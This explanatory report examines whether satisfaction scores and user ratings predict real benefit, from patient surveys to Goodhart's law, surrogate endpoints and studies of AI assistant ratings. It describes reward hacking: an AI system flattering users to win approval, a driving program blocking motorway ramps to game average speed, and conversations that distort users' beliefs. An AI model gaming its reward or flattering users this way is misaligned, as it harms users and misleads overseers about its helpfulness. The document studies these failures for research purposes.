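Xu, Buta and colleagues examined data from the same survey in *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient-Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*, separating deaths that medical care could have prevented from those it couldn't. Satisfaction was significantly related only to deaths that care could not have prevented, as one would expect if satisfied patients were sicker in ways the survey missed. Of the five survey questions, only the one about time spent with the patient was significantly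 related to mortality, and doctors spend more time with gravely ill people. More than half the patients moved to a different quarter of the satisfaction scale within a year, so a single year's rating is a poor guide to the care someone received over several years.

This reanalysis doesn't rule out harm from unnecessary treatment, since the result for preventable deaths may have been non-significant because there were few such deaths. But unmeasured illness now looks like the better explanation for much of the difference in mortality.

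### Satisfaction and the quality of care

Most other research links satisfaction with better care or finds no link. Doyle and colleagues reviewed 55 studies in *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience* (2013) and found that better patient experience was generally associated with safer and more effective care. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* breaks down the review's findings as 77% positive associations, 22% no association and under 1% negative associations.

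A newer review, *Evidence on the links between patient experience and safety* (King, Ainley and colleagues, 2026), was less encouraging. Of its 30 studies, all of hospital or specialist care, seven consistently linked better patient experience with greater safety, six found no link and 17 had mixed results. None was a randomised trial, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. But no study found that patients had worse experiences where care was safer. Patients' ratings therefore seem to be a noisy measure of safety, but they don't show the reversal that Carrell and West found in student evaluations.

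One likely reason is that patient surveys ask about things that patients can observe and that are useful in themselves. Someone who understands a doctor's explanation is more likely to take the right pills. *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality* (Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues, 2014) reports that patients with better experiences follow recommended treatment more closely. A calculus student, by contrast, has to judge the teaching before taking the courses that depend on it.

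Confounding can also make satisfaction look more useful than it is. In *The Relationship between Patient Satisfaction with Service Quality and Survival*, Lis, Patel and Gupta (2015) found that satisfied cancer patients lived longer, but warned that people who feel healthier may be both more satisfied and more likely to survive. Comparing hospitals instead of patients doesn't remove the problem. *Association of patient experience and the quality of hospital care* found that better patient experience went with fewer readmissions (a correlation of −0.33) and fewer infections in 17 Saudi hospitals, possibly because well-run hospitals have both cleaner wards and politer staff.

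Sanghavi, McWilliams and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings*, tested more directly whether patients give higher ratings for unnecessary treatment. They studied the patients of 100,743 primary care professionals in Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people. For each professional, they estimated how often patients received eight services that usually do no good, such as scans for ordinary back pain. They took the ratings from a separate sample of each professional's patients. This matters because a person who values healthcare highly may both seek more of it and rate it more generously.

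The researchers divided the professionals into ten groups by how much unnecessary care their patients received. On most questions, including the overall rating of care, average ratings in any two groups differed by less than 0.06 points out of 10. The exception was waiting times, which patients who received the most unnecessary care rated 0.45 points lower than those who received the least. Sanghavi and colleagues did not test what happens when a patient asks for a scan and the doctor refuses, but doctors who provided less unnecessary care overall got about the same ratings as those who provided more.

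Fenton and colleagues cite research in which doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for acute back pain. Those doctors may have differed from others in ways besides their pay. But if the pay incentive did cause the extra scans, doctors provided unnecessary care because they believed patients wanted it, and they may not have known that it probably did little for their ratings.

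## Why a score that predicts an outcome can fail as a training target

A hotel clerk who begs for a 10 knows that the score no longer reflects the service. Training an AI assistant on user approval can also make approval stop reflecting how much its responses help users, even if nobody cheats and the two were correlated in its earlier responses.

### Goodhart's law

This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he warned that a pattern in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, credit the better-known wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

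Both versions are too sweeping, since some measures work well as targets. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) mentions a car windscreen fitting firm whose output rose after it began paying workers per windscreen. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail.

In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, the score equals the goal plus random error, so choosing the highest scores also favors errors that happen to raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will be worse players than their height suggests, but probably still better than average.

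The extremal variant arises when someone pushes the score beyond the range in which its relation to the outcome was observed. A friendly explanation may help a user more than a curt one, but we can infer little from that about an explanation five times as friendly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same problem in AI training, where strong optimisation leads to outputs that the rating data barely cover.

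In the causal variant of Goodhart's law, a score correlates with the goal, but raising the score doesn't advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative.

In the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, other people respond to the measure, like the rental staff who were rumoured to alter customers' phone numbers. *Goodhart's law and machine learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) shows that an analyst can sometimes account for manipulation in advance when designing a prediction formula. The analyst has to know how burdensome manipulation is for the people doing it, and few companies know this about their own staff.

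Simple regressional error makes the improvement smaller than the score suggests. The other three can leave people worse off than before.

### A worked example

Suppose that two features of a response matter, its quality (q) and its flattery (f). Users like both equally, but flattery does them some harm, perhaps by leaving a mistake uncorrected:

approval = q + f

benefit = q − 0.5f

Across the assistant's existing responses, q and f vary independently, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Approval and benefit then have a covariance of 0.5 and variances of 2 and 1.25. Their correlation is 0.5 ÷ √(2 × 1.25), or about 0.32, so approval does predict benefit among these responses. This is well above the correlation of 0.18 in the Dutch data between top-2-box satisfaction and staying.

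Now suppose that a developer trains the assistant for approval. Training can raise average quality only to 1, because the assistant doesn't know enough to do better, but it can raise flattery without limit. If quality rises first, the averages change like this:

| Approval | Quality | Flattery | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | −0.5 |

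At an approval of 3, users are no better off than before training, and at 4 they are worse off. If quality and flattery rise together instead, benefit peaks at only 0.5, when approval reaches 2, and then falls in the same way.

The two formulas hold at every step. Users' tastes and the harm from a given amount of flattery stay the same, but the extra approval now comes entirely from flattery. This can't be predicted from the correlation of 0.32, which doesn't measure how far training can raise each feature. If flattery could rise only to 1 and quality had no limit, the original correlation would be the same, but an approval of 4 would mean a quality of 3 and a benefit of 2.5.

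### Choosing among existing responses

With the same numbers, selecting responses by approval raises the average benefit if the assistant itself doesn't change. Among existing responses, an extra point of approval comes on average half from quality and half from flattery, so benefit is 0.25 points higher on average. If quality and flattery follow bell curves and a developer keeps the best-liked of every four responses, the average benefit rises by about 0.36. Keeping only the best-liked 1% gives an average approval of about 3.8 and an average benefit of about 0.9. The trained assistant had nearly the same approval, at 4, but a benefit of −0.5.

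Meta's training also kept the best of four responses at each step. One such step resembles selection from a fixed pool, but it changes the assistant, so the next four responses come from a different pool. After thousands of steps, there may be little room left to improve quality.

Even selection from a fixed pool can go wrong if the errors in the score are sometimes enormous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study a score that equals the goal plus an independent error. When both follow bell curves, the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers weakens very slowly as selection gets stricter, and choosing by score keeps helping. But if very large errors are much more common than very large values of the goal, the top scorers mostly have large errors. Stricter selection then becomes either useless or harmful, which they call weak and strong Goodhart respectively. *Take Goodhart Seriously*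 (2025) calls it "benign Goodhart" when the goal has more extreme values than the error and optimisation remains useful.

For the dangerous case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting a fraction no smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between score and goal. With a correlation of 0.99, a developer could keep just the top 14%, but with 0.9 it would have to keep about the top half. Below about 0.71 the formula exceeds 100%, so the developer could not select at all, and the survey scores' correlations with customers' later behaviour were all far below that. The rule is a cautious one for one kind of error, and it is needlessly strict if the errors follow a bell curve. But a developer may not know which kind of error its ratings have, since extreme cases are by definition rare in the data.

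### Limiting the change

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) considers a proxy that correlates with the true goal under some existing behaviour. It defines reward hacking as optimising that proxy and doing worse on the true goal than the existing behaviour did. One remedy is to keep the trained assistant close to the one whose responses people rated.

In one simulation, a program controls a few self-driving cars among human drivers. The goal is to shorten everyone's commute, and the proxy is average speed, which correlates with shorter commutes when all the cars drive normally. When trained to maximise average speed, the program learned to block the motorway's entry ramps with its cars. Traffic on the motorway sped up while the cars on the ramps stood still, and the commute measure became about 25 times worse. With a well-chosen penalty for departing from normal driving,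 the commute measure improved to about half its original level. A penalty also gave better results in a similar comparison using a language model.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a minimum gain in the true goal:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are in standard deviations, r is the original correlation, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how far behaviour has moved. With a weaker correlation, the same movement needs a larger proxy gain to be safe. In the worked example, if quality and flattery rise together, the guarantee holds only until approval has risen by about 0.6, although benefit keeps rising until approval reaches 2. The guarantee is therefore conservative, and a developer who relied on it would give up some real improvement.

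The χ² measure penalizes responses that were rare before training much more heavily than the KL penalty that developers normally use. If training raises the probability of a response from 1% to 10%, each use of it adds 2.3 to the KL measure and 9 to χ². If the probability started at 0.001%, each use adds about 9 to KL and 10,000 to χ². Neither measure depends on whether the response is flattering or accurate.

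### What the score leaves out

Training can also do harm when every feature it encourages is good. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a recommendation system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is the hardest. The designer tells the system to maximise revenue and engagement quality.

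Suppose the system starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 16. Shifting towards revenue and engagement raises the total at first, to 20 when all four are at 5. But the system continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being are zero, and the total falls to about 14. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under fairly general conditions, optimising any fixed measure that leaves something out eventually does harm. They also show that a designer who keeps revising the measure can avoid this. A reply of limited length involves a similar trade-off, since reassurance takes up space that a warning could have used.

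In a related result from economics, *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) showed that paying people on a measure other than the employer's real objective generally gives imperfect incentives. Gibbons summarises Baker's later work as saying that a performance measure is valuable if it induces valuable actions, not if it correlates highly with the objective. For example, a division's earnings and its company's share price may both rise and fall with the economy, but managers paid on earnings may still neglect the long term.

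Hearts could likewise correlate with outcomes across conversations because users with easy questions give more hearts and get more out of the assistant, whatever the responses are like. Training can't make users' questions easier, so it can't improve outcomes through that part of the correlation.

A reward model that judges existing responses well won't necessarily work well for training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tested reward models' accuracy on a benchmark and also used some of them to train assistants. Reward models with middling to good benchmark scores, from 49.8 to 68.5, produced assistants of about the same quality. Results were much worse when the reward model and the assistant came from different base models or had been trained on different kinds of prompt.

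### What a valid stand-in requires

Cancer researchers may have to wait years to learn whether a drug saves lives, so they often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour size, instead. *Informed decision‐making* quotes a strict definition that the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989, under which a valid test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome.

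The main condition is that the surrogate captures the treatment's entire effect on the outcome. Among patients whose tumours are the same size, those who took the drug should have the same prospects as those who didn't. Approval fails this condition in the worked example. An assistant with a quality of 1 and no flattery has an approval of 1 and a benefit of 1, while one with no quality and a flattery of 1 has the same approval but a benefit of −0.5.

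*Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of a multiple sclerosis drug, sets out the usual four-part test for a surrogate. The drug must improve the surrogate, it must improve the outcome, the two must correlate, and the drug's effect on the outcome must no longer be significant after adjusting for the surrogate. Most of the marketing evidence on satisfaction scores concerns only the correlation.

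Few surrogates are likely to meet the full standard, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes as probably unrealistic. Passing the test isn't conclusive either, because a small study may miss a remaining effect. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* also notes that something else may cause both the surrogate and the outcome. A treatment can then improve a surrogate that normally goes with good outcomes and still do harm, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a commercial version, in which a product change increases short-term engagement but reduces long-term retention.

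Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term outcomes, instead of relying on one, to estimate a long-term effect. They use an experiment that recorded only short-term outcomes and a separate dataset that also includes the long-term outcome. They use the second dataset to learn how to predict the long-term outcome from the short-term ones, then apply the prediction to both groups in the experiment. The difference between the groups' predictions is the estimated long-term effect. This works if the groups in the experiment are comparable, the short-term outcomes capture the whole effect, and the relation between short-term and long-term outcomes is the same in both datasets.

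They tested the method on a job training programme in California. They hid the long-term results from Riverside and predicted them using data from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. With six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, the prediction came close to the programme's actual effect over nine years. The result is impressive, but the other three places were running the same programme in the same state, so the relation between short-term and long-term results had a good chance of holding in Riverside too.

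In the worked example, an index fitted to the old responses using approval alone would count each point of approval as 0.25 points of benefit. It would predict a benefit of 1 for the assistant with an approval of 4, when the true figure is −0.5. An index with separate measures of quality and flattery would give the right answer, but only if the developer has thought to measure flattery and each point of flattery does the same harm at levels nobody has observed.

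### Evidence from online platforms

Technology companies routinely use short-term measures this way. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms, who met for a day to compare experience. They largely agreed that changes with good short-term effects rarely have bad long-term ones. In 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

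Most of the exceptions involved pricing, aggressive attempts to raise revenue, or the quality of content. Facebook removed some of its ranking penalties, including one for clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months.

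This is fairly reassuring about choosing between finished versions of a product, but less so about training. Sigerson and colleagues note that companies usually stop the experiments with the worst early results, so nobody learns how those experiments would have ended. They also describe "metric gaming". For example, a company might find that users active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and start sending everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but it would no longer predict activity on day 60 as it did before.

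*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared two ways of choosing customers for an intervention meant to raise revenue over 18 months. Choosing them with a surrogate index worked about as well as using actual 18-month revenue, though Sigerson and colleagues point out that the comparison had little statistical power. Choosing them by revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice.

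### What carries over from marketing

Some of the marketing findings should apply to AI assistants, because they concern how people answer questions. People who like a product tend to rate everything about it highly, so rewording the question may not help much. People who have given up on it mostly don't answer. Users give hearts so rarely that missing answers probably skew them at least as much as they skew surveys.

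The size of the correlations is much less likely to carry over. Many of the marketing studies compared companies, while a reward model compares single responses. In the Dutch data, differences between firms predicted retention better than differences between customers of the same firm. Users who give many hearts may likewise return more often because they enjoy the assistant in general, in which case getting one more heart from them would do little to bring them back. Athey and colleagues warn that applying results from one unit to another, such as from postcodes to individuals, requires additional assumptions.

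Marketing researchers also mostly measured a different outcome, which was whether the company gained. For ordinary products this is some evidence that customers gain as well, because someone whose running shoes hurt will buy another brand. But the user of an assistant may never find out that its legal or medical advice was wrong. The calculus students at the Air Force Academy were in a similar position, and gave higher ratings to professors whose students did worse in later courses. Studies of ratings in teaching and medicine are therefore probably a better guide to users' benefit than studies of revenue.

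Most of the scores in the marketing studies were not being optimised. The closest parallel to training on user approval is an employee whose bonus depends on ratings, but an employee has limited time and may be embarrassed to beg for high ratings. Training has only the restraints the developer builds in, so a weak correlation in a customer survey could understate the risk of training on approval. The correlation could also overstate that risk, because a developer can add a penalty for drift or a separate check on accuracy, and can discard a version that turns out badly.

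AI developers have a large advantage over marketing researchers, who can't randomly assign companies to have satisfied customers. An assistant's developer can randomly give a new version to some users and find out whether it caused them to come back. Sigerson and colleagues estimate that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users each run at least 10,000 experiments a year.

However, most such experiments last two weeks or less and record only what users do in the product. To learn whether users benefited, a developer would have to follow them for longer and collect other data, such as students' marks in an exam taken without the assistant. It would also need to do this for many pairs of versions. A test with a million users can measure precisely how two versions differ in hearts and in benefit, but it provides only one example of whether the version with more hearts was better for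 users.

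## What users' ratings of AI assistants predict

Most published evidence on ratings of AI assistants comes from observing users. Users who give good ratings seem slightly more likely to come back, but there is much less evidence that they are better off. Very few users rate anything, and those who do are not typical.

### Whether satisfied users come back

At Meta, Han and colleagues tested whether new users' reactions on their first day with the company's chatbot predicted whether they would still be active 8 to 14 days later. For each user, they calculated the proportion of hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down. They then used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome change with each predictor. Their controls included how many prompts the user sent that day and how often they generated images. The results are for an increase of ten percentage points in each reaction:

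| First-day reaction | Odds ratio for still being active |
|---|---|
| Heart | 1.08 |
| Thumbs-up | 1.05 |
| Thumbs-down | 0.93 |

All three odds ratios were statistically significant. A thumbs-down (0.93) predicted leaving about as strongly as a heart (1.08) predicted staying, since 1 ÷ 0.93 is also about 1.08. Han and colleagues chose to train on hearts partly because hearts had a higher odds ratio than thumbs-up (1.08 versus 1.05), but they give no confidence intervals, so the difference may be noise.

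A single user's heart rate can easily be ten percentage points above another's, since one heart in ten prompts is enough. Hearts are so rare that a new version of the chatbot can't raise the average across all users by nearly that much. If a new version doubled the rate from one message in a thousand to two, and hearts really did cause people to stay, the odds of staying would rise by less than 0.1%. If a fifth of users normally stay, that is about 12 extra users in every 100,000.

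The regression also can't show that hearts, or the responses that earned them, caused anyone to stay. Hearts are most common when people bond with the chatbot, ask for recommendations or get help with personal writing, and users often leave one to close a conversation warmly. Someone who wants a companion may have more reason to return every day than someone who asked for the boiling point of ethanol, however good the answer was. Counting prompts and images doesn't remove that difference. The period is also short, two weeks compared with two years in the Dutch study of service firms.

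Users' other behaviour may predict whether they come back at least as well as their ratings do. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, studied Asta, an assistant from the Allen Institute for AI that finds scientific papers and writes reports citing them. First-time users who gave a report a thumbs-up were likely to return, and those who did nothing with the report were the least likely. Clicking through to a paper predicted return at least as well as a thumbs-up, and was far more common. Users clicked a link in at least 15% of reports from the paper-finding tool, but rated fewer than 2% of all reports. Similarly, in the New Zealand study of business customers, past spending predicted future spending better than the recommendation score did.

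Haddad and colleagues also had a language model judge the quality of Asta's written reports. Of the users who got a high-quality report, 62.3% returned, compared with 54.7% of those who got a low-quality one. Better reports may have brought some people back, but most people returned even after a low-quality report.

An AI assistant can also get high satisfaction scores when most of its users don't return. *Learning from AVA* (2026) describes an assistant for policy and development research. Of 100 people who answered a pop-up survey, 72% were satisfied and would recommend it to a colleague, but 73.4% of all users had only one session. The survey probably missed many people who left quickly. Some users may also have had only one question, and the return rate was no worse than usual for productivity apps.

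### Who gives ratings

An assistant gets more ratings if it asks for them. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) studied an assistant on Amazon's Alexa devices that guides people through recipes and home repairs. The assistant asked users to rate each conversation from 1 to 5 at the end, and they rated 16.7% of about 30,000 conversations. The ratings still clustered at 1 and 5, which suggests that people with lukewarm opinions mostly didn't leave a rating.

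Unrequested ratings are probably even less representative. According to *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), people tend to leave feedback when something delights them or, far more often, when something breaks. The paper cites one deployed system whose estimated quality was 34% from raw feedback and 83% after correction. The corrected figure depends on the correction method, but uneven rating rates can easily produce a gap that large. If 83% of responses are good and users are ten times as likely to rate a bad response as a good one, only about a third of the ratings will be positive.

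Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because a million ratings gathered this way will also be about one-third positive. A developer could still compare two versions if the same kinds of people rated both for the same reasons. But if a new version differs only in crashing less often, many of the angriest ratings disappear, and the rise in the approval rate overstates the improvement. Hearts have a different problem, since a user who doesn't leave one may be content, indifferent or furious.

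Ratings also depend on what people have used before. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed people from technology-focused online communities and professional networks about seven AI assistants. People whose first AI assistant was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who had come to it from a competitor. Habit may explain the difference, or people who try several assistants may be harder to please. A developer that attracts many users from its rivals might therefore see its average rating fall even if its product had not got worse.

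More than 80% of respondents used at least two assistants, so someone who keeps returning to one may do most of their work with another. Average satisfaction did not differ significantly between Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, but the main sample included only about 60 users each of Claude and DeepSeek, so the survey could have missed a moderate difference.

### Approval of conversations that may harm the user

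Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, came closer to measuring users' interests. They examined conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for signs of what they call situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered in this sense if they have false beliefs about their situation, make value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or act against their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so the researchers mostly looked for the potential for disempowerment, in three forms:

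- **Reality distortion potential:** the assistant could lead the user to false beliefs, for example by confirming that the government is following them.
- **Value judgement distortion potential:** the user hands moral judgements to the assistant, for example by asking who is right in a quarrel and accepting its verdict.
- **Action distortion potential:** the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values, for example by having the assistant script every message to a romantic partner.

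Claude itself classified each form as absent, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95% of the labels the researchers checked were within one level of the human label. They called disempowerment "actualised" if the conversation contained evidence that it had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the assistant had written.

Severe cases were rare. The most common form, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025. Moderate or severe potential of any form appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

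To see what users thought of such conversations, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They calculated how often people gave a thumbs-up instead of a thumbs-down, and compared moderate and severe cases with the average for all rated conversations:

| Form of distortion | Potential | Actualised |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Above average | Above average |
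| Value judgement | Above average | Well below average |
| Action | Above average | Well below average |

Sharma and colleagues suggest that people who regret an action know something went wrong, while people with distorted beliefs may not. This is plausible, but the way the researchers identified actualised cases also partly explains the ratings. Someone who writes that they instantly regretted sending a message is unlikely to give a thumbs-up, while someone who thanks the assistant for opening their eyes probably will. The figure for actualised value judgement distortion may also be based on few conversations, since the researchers found no cases in the December sample.

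The results for potential are more informative because they depend less on whether the user sounded pleased. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across all subjects, so it is unlikely to be explained by personal conversations getting better ratings than technical ones, where users can see whether the code runs.

The researchers acknowledge two limits. Users rated whole conversations, so a thumbs-up may have been for something other than the worrying part. The researchers also don't know how the same users would have rated a different reply, and some might have preferred an assistant that challenged them.

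The study also can't show which conversations with potential for harm led to actual harm, because it looked at single conversations and not at what happened to people afterwards. A person who sends an apology drafted by Claude may repair a friendship and have no regrets, in which case the thumbs-up was deserved. But conversations with these warning signs get more approval than average, so a developer could not use low ratings to find the harmful ones.

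The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose during 2025, with a sharp increase around June. The researchers couldn't tell whether the assistant, its users or the people giving ratings had changed. If assistants made fewer basic mistakes, for example, users would complain about those mistakes less often, and personal conversations would make up more of the feedback even if they were no more common than before.

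Anthropic does not train Claude on thumbs-up ratings alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to pick the highest-scoring one from larger and larger groups. The share of disempowering replies among those picked changed little as the groups grew, so the reward model did not favour such replies as users' ratings did, nor did it filter them out.

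### Ratings and the quality of help

In the study of the Alexa assistant, a user's progress through a recipe or repair is a rough measure of whether the assistant was useful. The average rating was 3.05 among people who didn't start a task, 3.84 among those who did, and 4.17 among those who finished one. Ratings were therefore higher among people who got further, although people who liked the assistant from the start may have been more willing to finish.

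Users' ratings are only loosely related to what happens in the conversation. Ferreira and colleagues compared ratings with 39 features of the conversations, including how far users got in the task, how much they said and how long they took to reply. Progress through the task had the highest correlation, at 0.26, which corresponds to about 7% of the variation in ratings.

Three annotators then read 100 of the conversations and rated them from the user's point of view. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with one another but only 0.24 with the users' own. When the researchers reduced every rating to positive (3 to 5) or negative (1 or 2), the annotators agreed with users 61% of the time. This is barely better than the 60% they would have reached by calling every conversation positive, since the sample had 20 conversations at each rating level.

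Strictness explains less of the disagreement between annotators and users than it seems to. Ferreira and colleagues think the annotators were stricter, since they gave an average of 2.7 compared with users' 3.4, but 3.4 is the average for all rated conversations. The annotators rated a sample with equal numbers of each user rating, so the users' average for it must be 3.0. A better explanation may be that the two groups knew different things. The annotators couldn't taste the dinner, and users may not have noticed that the assistant had skipped a step. A developer who replaces users' ratings with annotators' therefore gets scores that are more consistent but measure something different.

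Most users never give a rating, so researchers also try to infer satisfaction from what people do. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, studied the AI summaries that appear above search results. They used a pop-up below the summary to collect 6,589 ratings from about 5,400 users of a commercial search engine. In ordinary search, spending more than 30 seconds on a clicked page is a sign of satisfaction. When there is an AI summary, the same behavior may mean that the summary failed and the user had to look elsewhere, or that the summary made the user curious to read more.

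Wang and colleagues therefore trained a language model to interpret each action in context before predicting the rating, and it did better than the existing methods they compared it with. This could help a company estimate satisfaction among people who ignore pop-ups. But the method predicts satisfaction without checking whether the summary was true, so it would count a user who was pleased with a false summary as a success.

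### Forecasting which model users will like

Han and colleagues proposed using their reward model to screen new versions of Meta's chatbot before release. To check whether it could predict the results of user tests, they applied it to ten versions that had not been directly trained to earn hearts. The reward model's average scores for these versions had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had recorded in A/B tests.

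With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, so the forecast was good even at the low end. The reward model also scored individual responses with a heart above those without one about 85% of the time, in conversations more recent than any in its training data. Averaging over thousands of prompts cancels much of the remaining error, which helps explain why the forecast for a whole version was so accurate.

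Both tests compared the hearts the reward model predicted with the hearts users actually gave. They show that the model can replace asking users, but the results would have been just as good if hearts had nothing to do with users' interests.

The regression on first-day reactions doesn't fill this gap, because it compared users, not versions. To fill it, Meta would need to show that versions that received more hearts also kept more users. Han and colleagues warn that retention is much harder to forecast from a model's responses than hearts are, partly because so much time passes before retention can be measured. A link between hearts and retention would show a benefit to Meta, but showing a benefit to users would still require separate evidence.

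### Better memory with the same satisfaction

An improvement in a model may also leave ratings unchanged. *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) tested this with an AI diary companion that 40 people used for four months. Participants rated each session from 1 to 7, so the results don't depend on who chose to leave feedback.

The researchers randomly assigned each session to one of seven kinds of memory. The simplest gave Luke only a summary of earlier conversations. The others added some or all of the original messages, or the ability to search them. On standard memory tests, which ask direct questions about past conversations, accuracy ranged from 19.7% with only the summary to 70.1% with the full history. Average satisfaction in every other condition was within 0.06 standard deviations of the summary-only average.

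The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. After excluding 11 people, mostly because their ratings hardly varied, the researchers had 1,270 sessions, or about 180 for each kind of memory. The margin of error for comparing two conditions was therefore about 0.2 standard deviations. Every version also had the summary, so the result applies only to memory added to it.

There may have been little for users to notice, because Luke seldom used what it could remember. One user planned to relax with some music that Luke had recommended. With the full history available, the model replied that this sounded like a perfect way to unwind, though it could name the artists when asked directly. The researchers found 72 occasions on which a user referred to an earlier conversation or tested Luke's memory. With the full history, the model correctly answered 78.8% of direct questions about the relevant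 facts, but only 22.2% of its natural replies showed that it remembered the subject.

In the 48 usable sessions with such an occasion, satisfaction was 0.56 standard deviations higher when the reply showed that the model remembered (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.98). Accuracy on direct questions was unrelated to satisfaction. This comparison was not randomised and the sample is small, but it makes sense that people rate the conversation they had rather than abilities they didn't see. Such occasions were a small part of the diary sessions, so even a large improvement in handling them would barely change the average rating.

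It does no harm if users of a diary companion don't notice an improvement, but they could also fail to notice an improvement in safety. If a new version gives better advice in a rare emergency, few users will encounter the difference, and average ratings will hardly change.

### Public leaderboards

The best-known comparison of models by users' opinions is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a public website. A visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a company's reputation can't influence it. Arena turns the votes into scores on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. The usual formula for the chance that model A beats model B is:

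P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B) ÷ 400))

According to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the general ranking in late November 2026 with 1527 points. Meta's Muse Wonder was fourth with 1511, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1503. By the formula, the leader would beat the seventh-placed model in only about 53% of votes that had a winner. Claude Fable 5.2 had the same score as Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. Perhaps the prompts that people type into a public website are now too easy to separate the best models. According to the summary, the scores reflect users' preferences and are not a test of ability.

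Arena's voters are volunteers interested in comparing AI. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed about 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. The most active 1% of voters, identified by network address, cast 22% of the votes. About 86% of the votes followed a single prompt and its two answers, so they mostly record a first impression.

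Chen and colleagues included only models that did not change during the period, so they could test whether the voters had changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1% overall, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The rise was similar when they compared each person's votes with that person's earlier ones, and people who started voting later were harsher from their first vote. Controlling for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts made little difference. The most likely explanation is that people had seen better AI and come to expect more.

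In 2024, voters became more likely to reject both answers, but when they picked a winner, they chose the stronger model in each pair about as often as before. This is a good reason to rank models by comparisons rather than separate ratings. Users give a thumbs-up to one answer on its own, so an unchanged assistant may receive fewer of them each month, and an improving one may seem not to improve. On Arena as a whole, an average model from August 2024 would have beaten one from May 2023 about 78% of the time, yet voters rejected both answers about as often at the end of that period as at the beginning.

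Developers can correct for rising standards by keeping a few unchanged models in the comparison. When Chen and colleagues used other models to estimate the monthly drift and subtracted it, the average rise in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

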